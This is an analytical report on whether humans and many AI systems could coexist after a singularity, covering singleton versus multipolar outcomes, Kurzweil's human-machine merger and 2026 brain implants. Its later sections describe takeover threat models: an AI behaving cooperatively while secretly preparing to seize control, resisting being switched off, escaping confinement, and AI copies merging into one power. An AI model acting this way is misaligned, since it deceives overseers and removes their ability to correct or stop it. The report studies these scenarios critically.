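# Whether humans and many parallel systems could live alongside superintelligence after a singularity

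## What the question asks

For about sixty years, mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have discussed what would happen if machines exceeded humans in general intelligence, a transition many of them call the singularity. Most of the discussion is about whether and when it will happen. Less of it is about the world afterwards and whether ordinary people would have a place in it. Some writers expect a single system to take control of the future. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects humans to merge with their machines, so no separate humans would remain to coexist with them. Others think that humans, technically enhanced humans and many machine systems could continue to live side by side on Earth, under some arrangement that keeps the strong from absorbing the weak.

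These people disagree about the future, but they also use the same words for different things, and it helps to separate the words first.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The statistician I. J. Good made the basic argument in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this rapid growth in capability, caused by AI systems improving AI systems, an intelligence explosion.

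Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (Vinge, 1993, *Technological Singularity*). Quotations usually omit this condition, which shows that he did not take the machine's obedience for granted. Most also omit the opening line of Good's paper, where he wrote that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

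The philosopher David Chalmers later put Good's reasoning into premises and a conclusion. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which the machines simply run faster. His example combines the two. Suppose each generation of machine needs two years, by its own clock, to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first successor takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says, but he sees no reason to think human brains are anywhere near the physical limit. He also qualifies the whole argument by saying that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", which include disasters, a lack of inclination to build it, and active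 prevention.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who brought the word "singularity" into this discussion in 1983, accepted Good's mechanism but used the word to describe its effect on foresight. He defined the singularity as the point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt it first, as "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe. He listed four ways to reach it: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part, which is that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If Vinge is right that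 we cannot see past the singularity, confident forecasts of machine domination and of peaceful coexistence are equally doubtful.

Kurzweil defines the singularity differently. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes it as a future period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. This period culminates in a human-machine merger, in which human minds join with artificial ones through implants, brain interfaces or uploading (transferring a mind from a brain to a computer). Afterwards, he writes, there will be "no distinction" between human and machine.

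Amnon Eden, who ran a think tank on the subject, examined whether these people were discussing one idea. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concluded that careful accounts share three elements: acceleration, a break in history, and superintelligence. But he found that they describe two very different events, the arrival of separate machine minds and the transformation of humans into something greater, and he blamed the shared name for a good deal of confusion. The difference is basic to coexistence because Good's account has two parties who might or might not get on, while Kurzweil's ends with only one. To avoid favoring either account, this section uses "singularity" to mean a period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and drives change too fast for unaided humans to follow.

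### Superintelligence, and where AI stood in late 2026

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) applies the word to any intellect that is far better than the best humans at nearly everything minds do, including scientific invention, good judgement and dealing with other people. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they are too loosely joined to count as intellects. Nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community", for example. The definition does not specify what the intellect is made of, so a sufficiently enhanced human could qualify. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence should be at least as far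 above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

No public system met that standard in December 2026, but the subject was no longer remote. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people were asking whether this was the beginning of superintelligence.

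Past forecasts give little help in dating a singularity. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades.

### One power at the top, or several

Bostrom also introduced the main term for counting powers, "singleton", which in set theory means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". At a minimum, this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

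Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and an uploaded person who had achieved world domination. He also counts cases with no ruler. A singleton could result if every advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, or if one moral code spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and outsiders benefited from joining, provided the shared values or code coordinated behaviour across the whole world. By the same reasoning, several AI systems could form a singleton through a union by agreement, in which they bind themselves to act as one, usually on a compromise between their goals, without any of them having defeated the others. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

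A singleton also does not have to run everything. Bostrom says that it "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants could choose its aims. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. A singleton may therefore hold supreme power but use very little of it, which leaves room for a great deal of diversity. However, a community living undisturbed under a singleton does so at the singleton's discretion, so its position is weaker than it may look from inside.

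The alternative is a multipolar outcome, a lasting state in which several powerful systems exist and none can overrule the rest. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, distinguishes two ways this might come about. They differ in what prevents any system from gaining what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world against all opposition. In the scenario he labels multipolar, such a lead is technically possible, but treaties, politics or the interplay of rivals stop anyone from getting it. In his "ecosystem" scenario, machine intelligence reaches a limit before any system can pull that far ahead. A network of interdependent agents forms, and nobody can shut it down because human life has come to depend on it, as it already does on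 power grids. The two would feel rather different to live in, because a balance that rests on treaties needs constant upkeep and could end with one failure, whereas a physical limit needs no upkeep.

### Four places for humans

The number of powers doesn't determine what happens to people. Chalmers asked what our place would be in a world where we had created machines more intelligent than we are, and answered, "There seem to be four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority, or integration."

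Chalmers passes over extinction quickly, as obviously undesirable. Under isolation, humans continue to exist with little or no contact with the superior systems. One or both groups might live in a virtual world of their own. Chalmers expects many people to dislike this, and compares it to a culture that shuts itself off from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, humans share a world with the machines and interact with them as inferiors. He doubts that this would work, because the machines would almost certainly function enormously faster than humans, and he thinks it would threaten to diminish the significance of human lives. It might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything, though he would still much prefer to be their peer. Under integration, humans become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by uploading and then enhancing the result.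 He says that matching the machines in the long run would probably mean giving up the biological brain altogether.

Chalmers mainly asks which option would be worth wanting. He objects that isolation would be unattractive, and a person who did not find it so could disagree. Whether isolation could last is a separate question. Earlier in his paper, he considers whether humans could confine a superintelligence to a virtual world, and concludes that it would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. Vinge had reached the same view by imagining a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. If they are right, humans could not enforce isolation themselves. It would last only as long as the superintelligence stayed away or something else kept it away.

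The list also treats "we" as one group with one outcome, though the four options don't require that. Some people could integrate while others stayed separate, and defenders of coexistence start from roughly this idea.

### A valley, a city, an industrial zone and a simulation

In this report, parallel systems are smaller self-governing worlds that run side by side. For example, four of them might share one river basin. The upper valley is home to farmers who are unenhanced humans, meaning they have kept their biological minds without machine additions. Enhanced people live in a city downstream. Some have implants and some are uploaded, and they think faster than the farmers and find conversation with them slow. AI systems run an industrial zone with no human residents on the plain beyond the city. Computers in a hall at the edge of the plain run a simulated world, whose inhabitants may seldom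 think about the river.

The four worlds all draw on the same planet. The farmers need water and sunlight, and the industrial zone could cover their fields with solar panels. The simulated world takes up hardly any land, but it can't run without electricity. The worlds also don't all experience time at the same rate. At the million-to-one ratio in Vinge's prison example, a border agreement that was one year old for the farmers in the valley would be a million years old for a mind in the industrial zone.

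Something has to enforce the boundaries, and it is called the guarantor. It might be a person, a public body, an AI or a treaty. If the guarantor can overrule all four worlds, it is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, however gently it behaves. If it cannot, and no single world can overrule the others either, the basin is multipolar, though a farmer living there might never be able to tell the two cases apart.

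### Three questions that often run together

Discussions tend to mix three questions: whether there will be one power or many, whether humans will survive as a distinct kind, and whether they will govern themselves. Most combinations of answers are possible.

| Outcome | Powers at the top | Do humans survive as a distinct kind? | Do they govern themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine keeps the peace and otherwise leaves the valley alone | One | Yes | Yes, within limits the machine sets |
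| A machine looks after humans as wards | One | Yes | No |
| Rival machine systems check one another and crowd humans out | Several | No | No |
| Everyone merges with machines, and rival cities of merged people remain | Several | No | The merged people do |
| Human, enhanced and AI-run worlds hold to a treaty that none can break alone | Several | Yes | Yes |

It would take a further argument to show that humans will disappear or lose their self-government if one system dominates, or that any of the systems will have people in them if many persist. Kurzweil's forecast concerns the survival of a distinct humankind and is compatible with one power or with many.

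Self-government is probably the hardest of the three to judge from outside. At best, Vinge hoped, humans would become their own successors and those who stayed unaltered would be treated benignly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". People in that position might hold elections, pass laws and believe they were in charge even if they weren't. A stricter test would be whether the valley could make a decision its stronger neighbours disliked, for example about water or who may settle there, and have it stand.

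## Kurzweil's view that humans will merge with their machines

Ray Kurzweil, who made his name with software that recognises text and speech, has made much the same forecast since the turn of the century. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029, people to start connecting their brains to them soon afterwards, and the two kinds of thinking to merge by 2045. He gives little attention to how separate groups would live side by side, such as unenhanced farmers sharing a river basin with an AI-run industrial zone. He does allow for people who remain unenhanced, and the terms on which they could do so matter more for coexistence than his dates.

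### From cheap computing to a waking universe

His argument starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, so information technology improves by a steady multiple and not by a steady amount. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an exchange with the transhumanist philosopher Max More, he set out the mathematics. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If power is proportional to knowledge (V = aW), and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power (dW/dt = bV), then dW/dt = abW, and both quantities grow exponentially. Kurzweil then lets spending on computers grow exponentially as well, so that the growth rate itself rises. That gives a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is also exponential. (The solution he printed has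 only t² in the exponent, so it understates his own equation.)

The roboticist Hans Moravec told Kurzweil that this was too cautious. He argued that independent inventions multiply one another's effects, so power might grow exponentially with knowledge (V = e^W), in which case the curve would reach infinity on a finite date. The two men agreed that the truth lay somewhere in between. How sharp the singularity would be therefore depends on an assumption that is hard to check in advance, because Moravec's curve can look like an ordinary exponential until shortly before that date.

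The trend has held up, but at a slower rate than Kurzweil first gave. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he said information technology doubled about every year. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he gives a doubling time of sixteen months for computing and reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have multiplied the amount by roughly 260,000.

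Kurzweil argues that cheap computing will lead to human-level AI, which he expects in 2029. He defines it by the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who question it by text can't tell it from a person. In 2005 he thought the hardware was the easy part, and expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain. He expected scanners to give scientists a detailed understanding of all the brain's regions within two decades, and programmers to borrow its methods. Many observers thought the 2029 date absurdly early. By 2024 Kurzweil could point out that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimates from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029, and at one point to 2026. Now that an AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, 2029 looks cautious if anything.

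Kurzweil expected knowledge of the brain to help people both build AI and merge with it. But developers built AI by training large neural networks on text, without first mapping the brain.

The merger Kurzweil predicts depends on nanotechnology. In 2005 he imagined billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, entering the brain through its capillaries and exchanging signals with neurons. By 2024 he was describing a link between the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, and computers in the cloud, where virtual neurons would act as further layers. He expects this link in the 2030s.

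A connected brain would end up mostly machine because its biological part has a fixed capacity while its artificial part keeps doubling. Suppose an implant supplied a thousandth as much thinking as the brain it sat in. If its capacity doubled every sixteen months, it would match the brain after about thirteen years and supply a thousand times as much thinking thirteen years after that. Kurzweil expects minds to have grown millions of times over by 2045. The biological part would become a negligible share of the mind without anyone having to decide to stop being biological.

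Kurzweil places the merger in a history of the universe with six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, DNA, brains, and technology, and the fifth is the merger of technology with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as physics allows, which Kurzweil calls the destiny of the universe. His exponential curves are evidence about computers. By themselves, they don't show that the universe has a destiny, or even that people will merge with computers. In 2002, More raised a related doubt. He accepted the trend but thought that organisations and habits would hold back its effects, and he wanted Kurzweil to call progress highly likely rather than inevitable. Kurzweil replied that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the curves, and that people were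 adopting each new technology faster than the last.

### Who counts as human

Kurzweil's particular objection to the idea of a separate human world is that no line between human and machine will survive. He wrote in 2005 that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will come from a civilisation that already mixes people with machines and their designers will have learned from the brain. He objected to More's phrase "the remaining human future" and preferred to call the time after the singularity "post biological" rather than "post human".

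This view rests on Kurzweil's definition of humans, in *So what is the singularity?* (2005), as the species that seeks to go beyond its limitations and succeeds. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him making the same point in November 2026 about whether people should merge with AI: "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans."

If, by this definition, whatever extends human intelligence is human, then a planet with no biological people on it could still be a human world, and Kurzweil's assurance that civilisation will remain human is no comfort to anyone in the valley. The definition also applies to the species as a whole, so a farmer who refuses an implant still belongs to the species that exceeds its limits, even if she has no wish to exceed hers. Kurzweil doesn't stick to the definition entirely. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an essay for the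 magazine The Futurist, he argues that machine intelligence should count as human, but also says that people with AI in their bodies will become more "machine" than "human".

Kurzweil's 2026 statement broadens the idea of merging further. He says that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done", and he counts that as people expanding who they are. On this reading, someone who uses an AI system has already begun to merge with it, without an implant. That makes the forecast much easier to fulfil, but a merger of this kind doesn't avoid the problem of coexistence as it was supposed to, because the person and the system are still separate and could come into conflict.

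Kurzweil describes AI as spread among many companies and users, not as one ruling machine. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, he said that human-level AI would come from thousands of small steps, each some company's next product, rather than from a single laboratory. He wrote in 2005 that new technologies tend to be decentralised. In a 2014 essay for Time, *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, he contrasted films in which a few people fight over "the AI" with a world in which one or two billion people have it in their hands. But he doesn't argue that this spread will last. In his account, a million machines can join into one and then separate again, so the number of dominant powers might change too quickly to count.

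### The people who decline

Kurzweil has long assumed that some people will refuse to merge with machines. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he called people who have no implants and still think with the neurons they were born with Mostly Original Substrate Humans, or MOSHs. In his forecast for 2099, everyone else vastly outnumbers them, and people without implants can't converse meaningfully with people who have them.

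Elsewhere, Kurzweil is more reassuring about people who stay biological. He wrote in 2005 that the merger "does not imply the end of biological intelligence", though biology would lose its place at the top. In the Edge talk he said that these people "really won't notice" the singularity, except that machines will appear to them as "transcendent servants" who meet their material and emotional needs. He expects this to take up a very small part of the machines' capacity.

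He also debates the question with himself in an imagined dialogue at the end of the 2005 book's first chapter. The speakers are "Ray", a woman from 2004 called Molly, a machine from 2048 called George, and some historical guests. Molly worries that if she stays biological she will be wasting matter that could run a billion faster Mollys, and that she will feel pressure to "go over to the other side". Ray tells her that she uses too little to make a difference. He says the whole biosphere amounts to less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, and that it will be worth keeping, just as people today try to preserve the rain forest. Molly answers that this is what she was afraid of. When George speaks of reverence, she says she will be his "revered pet". Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, adds that people will become contented pets but will not be free, a line he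 credits to Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

Kurzweil, to his credit, wrote Molly's lines as well as Ray's, and she probably gets the better of the exchange. Ray and George keep assuring her that the machines will preserve and provide for her, but nobody in the dialogue answers Ned's complaint about freedom.

### Whether the merged person survives

In the Edge talk, Kurzweil attributes the wish to leave human beings as they are to "a misplaced fond remembrance". Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs the Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society, has a different reason for refusing enhancement. She thinks people who undergo it might unknowingly end their lives. In the passage that Fortune quotes, she worries that microchips may be unable to support consciousness, in which case the procedure would leave a being that behaves like the patient but feels nothing. Even if the chips work, she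 writes, "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you."

Kurzweil replies that a person is a pattern. The particles in his body are different from those of a year ago, he says, but he is still the same man, much as the ripple behind a rock in a stream keeps its shape while the water passes through. Circuits that preserved the pattern would change him no more than metabolism already does. He overstates some of the biology. He says the skeleton renews itself within a year, but in adults this takes closer to ten, and most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime. The atoms inside those neurons do turn over, however, which is enough to support his argument.

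This deals well with a change of material, but Schneider's second worry is about a change of pattern, and Kurzweil promises an enormous one. He can reply that the change would be gradual. A woman of sixty has little in common with the child she was at four, yet nobody thinks the child died. That reply seems fair for the first few upgrades, but much less clearly so once the original pattern makes up only a millionth of the mind.

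Kurzweil also expects people to back up the details of their brains and have them re-created in a faster medium, which makes the problem of identity worse. If a technician starts the copy while the original is still alive, two people have an equal claim to the pattern, and they can't both be the one person who came in for the scan. So either having the same pattern isn't enough to make someone the same person, or staying the same person isn't what matters in survival. A patternist could accept the second answer, but many patients would not.

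It is hard to see what experiment could settle this. Anyone who had died in Schneider's sense would leave behind someone with all their memories, who would sincerely report that the operation had gone well. Contented people in the enhanced city therefore could not reassure the people in the valley, however many of them there were. A cautious farmer who waited for evidence might wait forever, which suggests that refusal would last even after the early adopters had reported back.

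### Whether refusers could hold out

Kurzweil thinks the gap between enhanced people and everyone else will close because prices fall. He estimates that information technology prices fall by about 50 per cent a year. In 2005 a product took roughly a decade to go from expensive and unreliable to cheap and good, and he expected that lag to shrink to two or three years by 2025. Although falling prices help people who want enhancement and can't afford it, they do nothing for people who don't want it.

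Kurzweil's economic claims also suggest that refusing to merge would be very expensive. In the Edge talk he said that by 2030 knowledge would account for practically all the value of products, and that mental output would matter most. He estimates that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, a figure that barely changes. He expects the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. If income followed mental output, unenhanced humanity would earn about a billionth of the total. Some people could live on rents or shares, but only if those who had merged respected their property rights.

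Kurzweil also argues that no computer company could stop making its products more powerful, because "it would be out of business". He doesn't take the argument further, but an unenhanced lawyer whose rivals had all been enhanced would surely face the same pressure. More's version of the singularity allows people to be at different stages of enhancement at the same time, which is roughly what a basin of parallel systems would need. Kurzweil, however, expects that mixed period to be brief.

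Refusing to merge might be hard even to define. Kurzweil says the singularity will come through many steps that each look benign and modest, and he counts cochlear implants for deafness and brain implants for Parkinson's disease among the early ones. People who wanted to refuse would have to decide whether to allow a cochlear implant, and then decide again about each new product. Émile Torres, a critic of the project, warns in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) that many people are getting used to a push to digitise the world, including humanity. Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, asks what people will surrender once companies stand between their minds and their machines. People could surrender it without ever making a clear choice.

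Kurzweil offers people who refuse to merge no way to defend themselves against force. In 2005 he wrote that the only protection against a hostile AI would be a more intelligent AI, because the civilisation with the most advanced technology has historically prevailed. A year later he wrote that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". On his premises, then, individuals who had to compete for work would mostly give in and merge. A community that needed little from the outside economy might last for a long time, but only if someone stronger protected it.

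### What brain implants could do in 2026

All of this assumes that the necessary brain–computer interface will be developed. In 2024 Kurzweil expected simple versions to affect daily life within the coming decade much as smartphones do. In late 2026 they were experimental medical devices.

The best-known company is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Its first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who uses a wheelchair. In *The Merge*, Vance describes him moving a cursor with his mind. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体 reports in *420亿估值背后* (2026) that in July 2026 Neuralink showed a trial participant steering a powered wheelchair by thought, and notes that the company was still in clinical testing. Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, reports that in a separate trial the implant turns a patient's imagined speech into sound, in the voice the patient had before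 falling ill. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists a trial for restoring sight as upcoming.

In October Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second for a participant moving a cursor (Antipov, 2026, *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*), which is like picking correctly from about 2,500 equally likely options every second. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026) reports that this is faster than healthy people manage, and that Neuralink trained the AI that interprets the signals on 50,000 hours of brain recordings. One person using the device eight hours a day would take about seventeen years to produce that much, so the recordings probably come from dozens of people at most, and certainly not from thousands.

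This helps someone who can't move a great deal, but it is a small step towards merger, because the devices mainly read intentions from the brain and send them to a machine, without adding anything to the patient's thinking. In the Edge talk, Kurzweil said that enhancement would put artificial intelligence to work in billions of places inside the brain, rather than "just having one thin pipe" between the brain and a computer. Arbaugh's implant has 1,024 electrodes. If engineers doubled that number every sixteen months, the rate Kurzweil gives for computing per dollar, they would reach a billion in about 2050, but there is no particular reason to think that neurosurgery improves as fast as chips do.

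Kurzweil's first answer to this is that superhuman AI will design the interfaces. The October record gives that some support, since much of it seems to be due to AI trained on brain recordings. His second answer is to avoid surgery. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to build an interface from nanoparticles that people would inhale through the nose. Either approach might bring a jump instead of a steady doubling, and after the last two years of AI progress it would be rash to rule one out. Still, the interface half of his forecast looks late, perhaps by a decade or more, even though the AI half is on time or early.

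That matters for coexistence even if he is right about 2045. He presents AI as an extension of people and therefore not a competitor, but it can't extend their minds in his sense until the connection exists. If superintelligence comes first, everyone will have to live alongside it as an unenhanced human until the connection is made.

### A remnant on other people's terms

Suppose the merger is voluntary and some people refuse it, whether for Schneider's reason, for religious reasons, or because they like their lives as they are. Kurzweil's future would then still contain a separate human world. It would be small and biological, and the merged would not need anything it makes.

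In Kurzweil's account, this arrangement lasts because those who have merged with machines revere their origins and need very few resources to look after those who refuse. Both could well be true. When Ray says that the whole biosphere is worth keeping, George agrees and adds that this "has been the consensus for at least several years now". But the consensus is among George's kind, and Molly has no vote in it. Kurzweil estimates that such minds think at least a million times faster than she does, so they could decide the question again before she heard about it. The second reason is not much more secure, because it holds only while nobody has a better use for the valley.

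In Kurzweil's scheme, people who refuse to merge with machines would live well, but they would have no way to enforce their own decisions, and he names no one who would do it for them. If the merged humans decided to dam a river, for example, farmers who had refused to merge could only ask them to reconsider.

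## The case that one system would come to dominate

In Kurzweil's future, people who refuse to merge with machines depend on the goodwill of many enhanced neighbours. Other writers think one party would eventually dominate, so only its goodwill would matter. One AI might pull so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Copies of a single AI might run an economy so efficiently that divided economies fell behind. Rival AIs might decide to combine, or a few people might use AI to take over a powerful state. These arguments rest on different premises, so rejecting one does not answer the others.

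### A sudden lead

The best-known argument combines Good's intelligence explosion with a race. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says an AI's rate of improvement depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving it and how hard it is to improve. At first, humans supply most of the effort. After a point he calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Progress then speeds up unless improvements become harder to find about as fast as the effort grows.

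Whether one system comes to dominate depends on how far behind the second project is and how quickly the leading AI improves. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and Bostrom thinks a gap of a few months to a few years is typical of such races. If the leading AI went from human level to superintelligence in days, it would probably finish before any rival began the same transition. If it took decades, several projects would advance together. *The Polarity Problem* adds that, for one system to dominate, the others must also be too poorly established to defend themselves when it gains its power.

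Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson that AI would improve very quickly. Hanson expected improvements to come from many sources and to spread by trade. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists have learned an enormous amount without changing the brains they learn with, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own design would improve its ability to make further improvements.

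That year Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. If each atom that splits causes 0.9994 further splits on average, the reaction dies out after about 1,700 splits in all. At 1.0006, it keeps growing until something stops it. The two reactors would look almost identical from outside, and Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold with little warning.

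Since then, the leading AI models have come from companies with huge data centres rather than the kind of small, secretive project he had in mind. Because these companies use broadly similar designs, a discovery at one is often useful to the others. This makes an obscure team less likely to take the world by surprise, but the argument applies less to a large company that keeps its best methods to itself.

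The main objection is that a project starts out tiny compared with the rest of the world. One estimate in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace (2014), was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano noted that even this would give it only a modest share of world output, and that at 1,000 times it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a government was more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to take over the world. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump could be decisive, especially if it surprised people, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without one.

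Bostrom's defenders reply that a project doesn't need to own most of the economy if it can steal from other people or get them to fight on its behalf. They cite Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that the Spaniards had many local allies and that disease was a large part of why they won. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes AI forecasts, answered that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice. I think this is a fair reply about the allies, but the epidemics still make the conquests a poor measure of what intelligence can do alone.

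Kokotajlo (2019) also tried to make the case without assuming a sudden jump. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, he disputed the view that coalitions would offset any front-runner's lead if progress were continuous. If technology moved fifty times faster, a six-month lead would be worth twenty-five years at the old pace. But the same speed-up might help rivals catch up, which would shrink the lead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later wrote that within a few months he had realised one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", and he offered a revised version. The case for a sudden lead therefore still depends mainly on the leader's rise taking little time compared with its lead over rivals.

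### Whether the leader would use its advantage

A decisive advantage produces a singleton only if its holder uses it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to conquer the world. In the discussion that Grace led, one participant thought the United States could have done so by bombing Soviet cities. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and industry to the Germans a few years earlier.

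Bostrom doesn't think American restraint is much evidence of how machines would behave. A president with equal chances of ruling the world and losing the country would probably refuse the gamble, and would also have to persuade a cabinet and an army to go along with it. An AI whose goal could absorb unlimited resources might accept those odds, and it would have no cabinet to persuade. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI would behave cooperatively while preparing in secret, then act openly once resistance was hopeless.

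This argument assumes that the AI has a goal that gives it a reason to use its advantage. An AI whose only goal was to run a railway well might never use it. Bostrom would answer that even a modest goal is easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so the railway AI might still try to make sure that no rival could switch it off. But it could do that without taking over everything else, which would make it the kind of unobtrusive singleton he described in 2005.

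### Copies that share a goal

The argument from scale is that a system could come to dominate through its many copies, without being much more intelligent than other systems. Anyone with a useful AI has good reason to run many copies of it. *AGIs as collectives* points out that copies in contact with one another could share what they learn. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.) The same post observes that humans came to dominate chimpanzees because millions of people built on one another's knowledge, not because any one person was intelligent enough to do it alone.

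The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, asks how this would affect the size of companies. In many industries larger firms have an advantage, for instance because they can spread their fixed costs over more sales. But firms tend to stop growing at a certain size, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might mislead or misunderstand each other, and a thousand form 499,500.

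Dai thinks most of this cost arises because people want different things. Suppose a part costs one company 60 to make and is worth 100 to another. A price of 99 would suit them both, but the buyer won't admit what the part is worth, so the seller guesses, asks for 120 and loses the sale. Copies of one AI that were all loyal to the same person could ask each other what the part was worth and expect a truthful answer. They also wouldn't shirk or seek power for themselves. Bostrom had made a related point about secrecy, that an AI project would have no disgruntled staff for a rival to bribe.

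Considering efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control an entire economy. He expects some governments to notice this, put all their productive resources under one AGI, and outcompete countries that don't.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling but questioned several steps. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand, rather than that he disagreed with it. Loyal copies would still have to explain things to one another. Dai replied that a giant firm could let its divisions run themselves and step in only where coordination was worthwhile, and Shah came to think that conflicting aims were the larger problem. Dai was less sure by the end, because Hanson had said that even people with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly.

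Shah also had a political doubt, arguing that laws already stop companies from becoming too powerful and that a country with a less efficient economy doesn't vanish. Dai answered that such a country would fall steadily behind in resources and bargaining power until its opinions hardly counted. He recalled that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed to be winning, and admitted that this was also a warning about using theory to predict the future.

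Current systems don't obviously behave as the argument requires. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that language models don't cooperate with other instances by default, or treat another instance's task as partly their own. An owner could get round this by giving every copy the same overall goal. The unity would then come from the owner's instructions rather than from the copying, but Dai's argument would still work. If Goedecke is right, though, a million copies working for a million customers are not one power in any useful sense, at least for now.

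Even if Dai is right about costs, the argument has a gap. If two countries both put their economies under an AGI, there will be two giants, and efficiency alone doesn't determine which would win. Carl Shulman offers one possible explanation in a paper on digital copies of human minds, which Dai quotes. If economies could double in weeks, the first country to accept these copies as workers might soon be strong enough to disarm the rest. But this explanation again depends on a sudden lead, now held by a country instead of a machine. Without such a lead, the remaining giants would have to fight, live with each other or combine.

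### Rivals that agree to become one

Merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) notes that two corporations that want to cooperate can trade, which requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which avoids some of that but leaves them managing a larger staff who don't all share the owners' goals. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI, giving it a weighted average of their goals, and handing over everything they own. Dai thought that any society of AIs might voluntarily become a singleton in this way.

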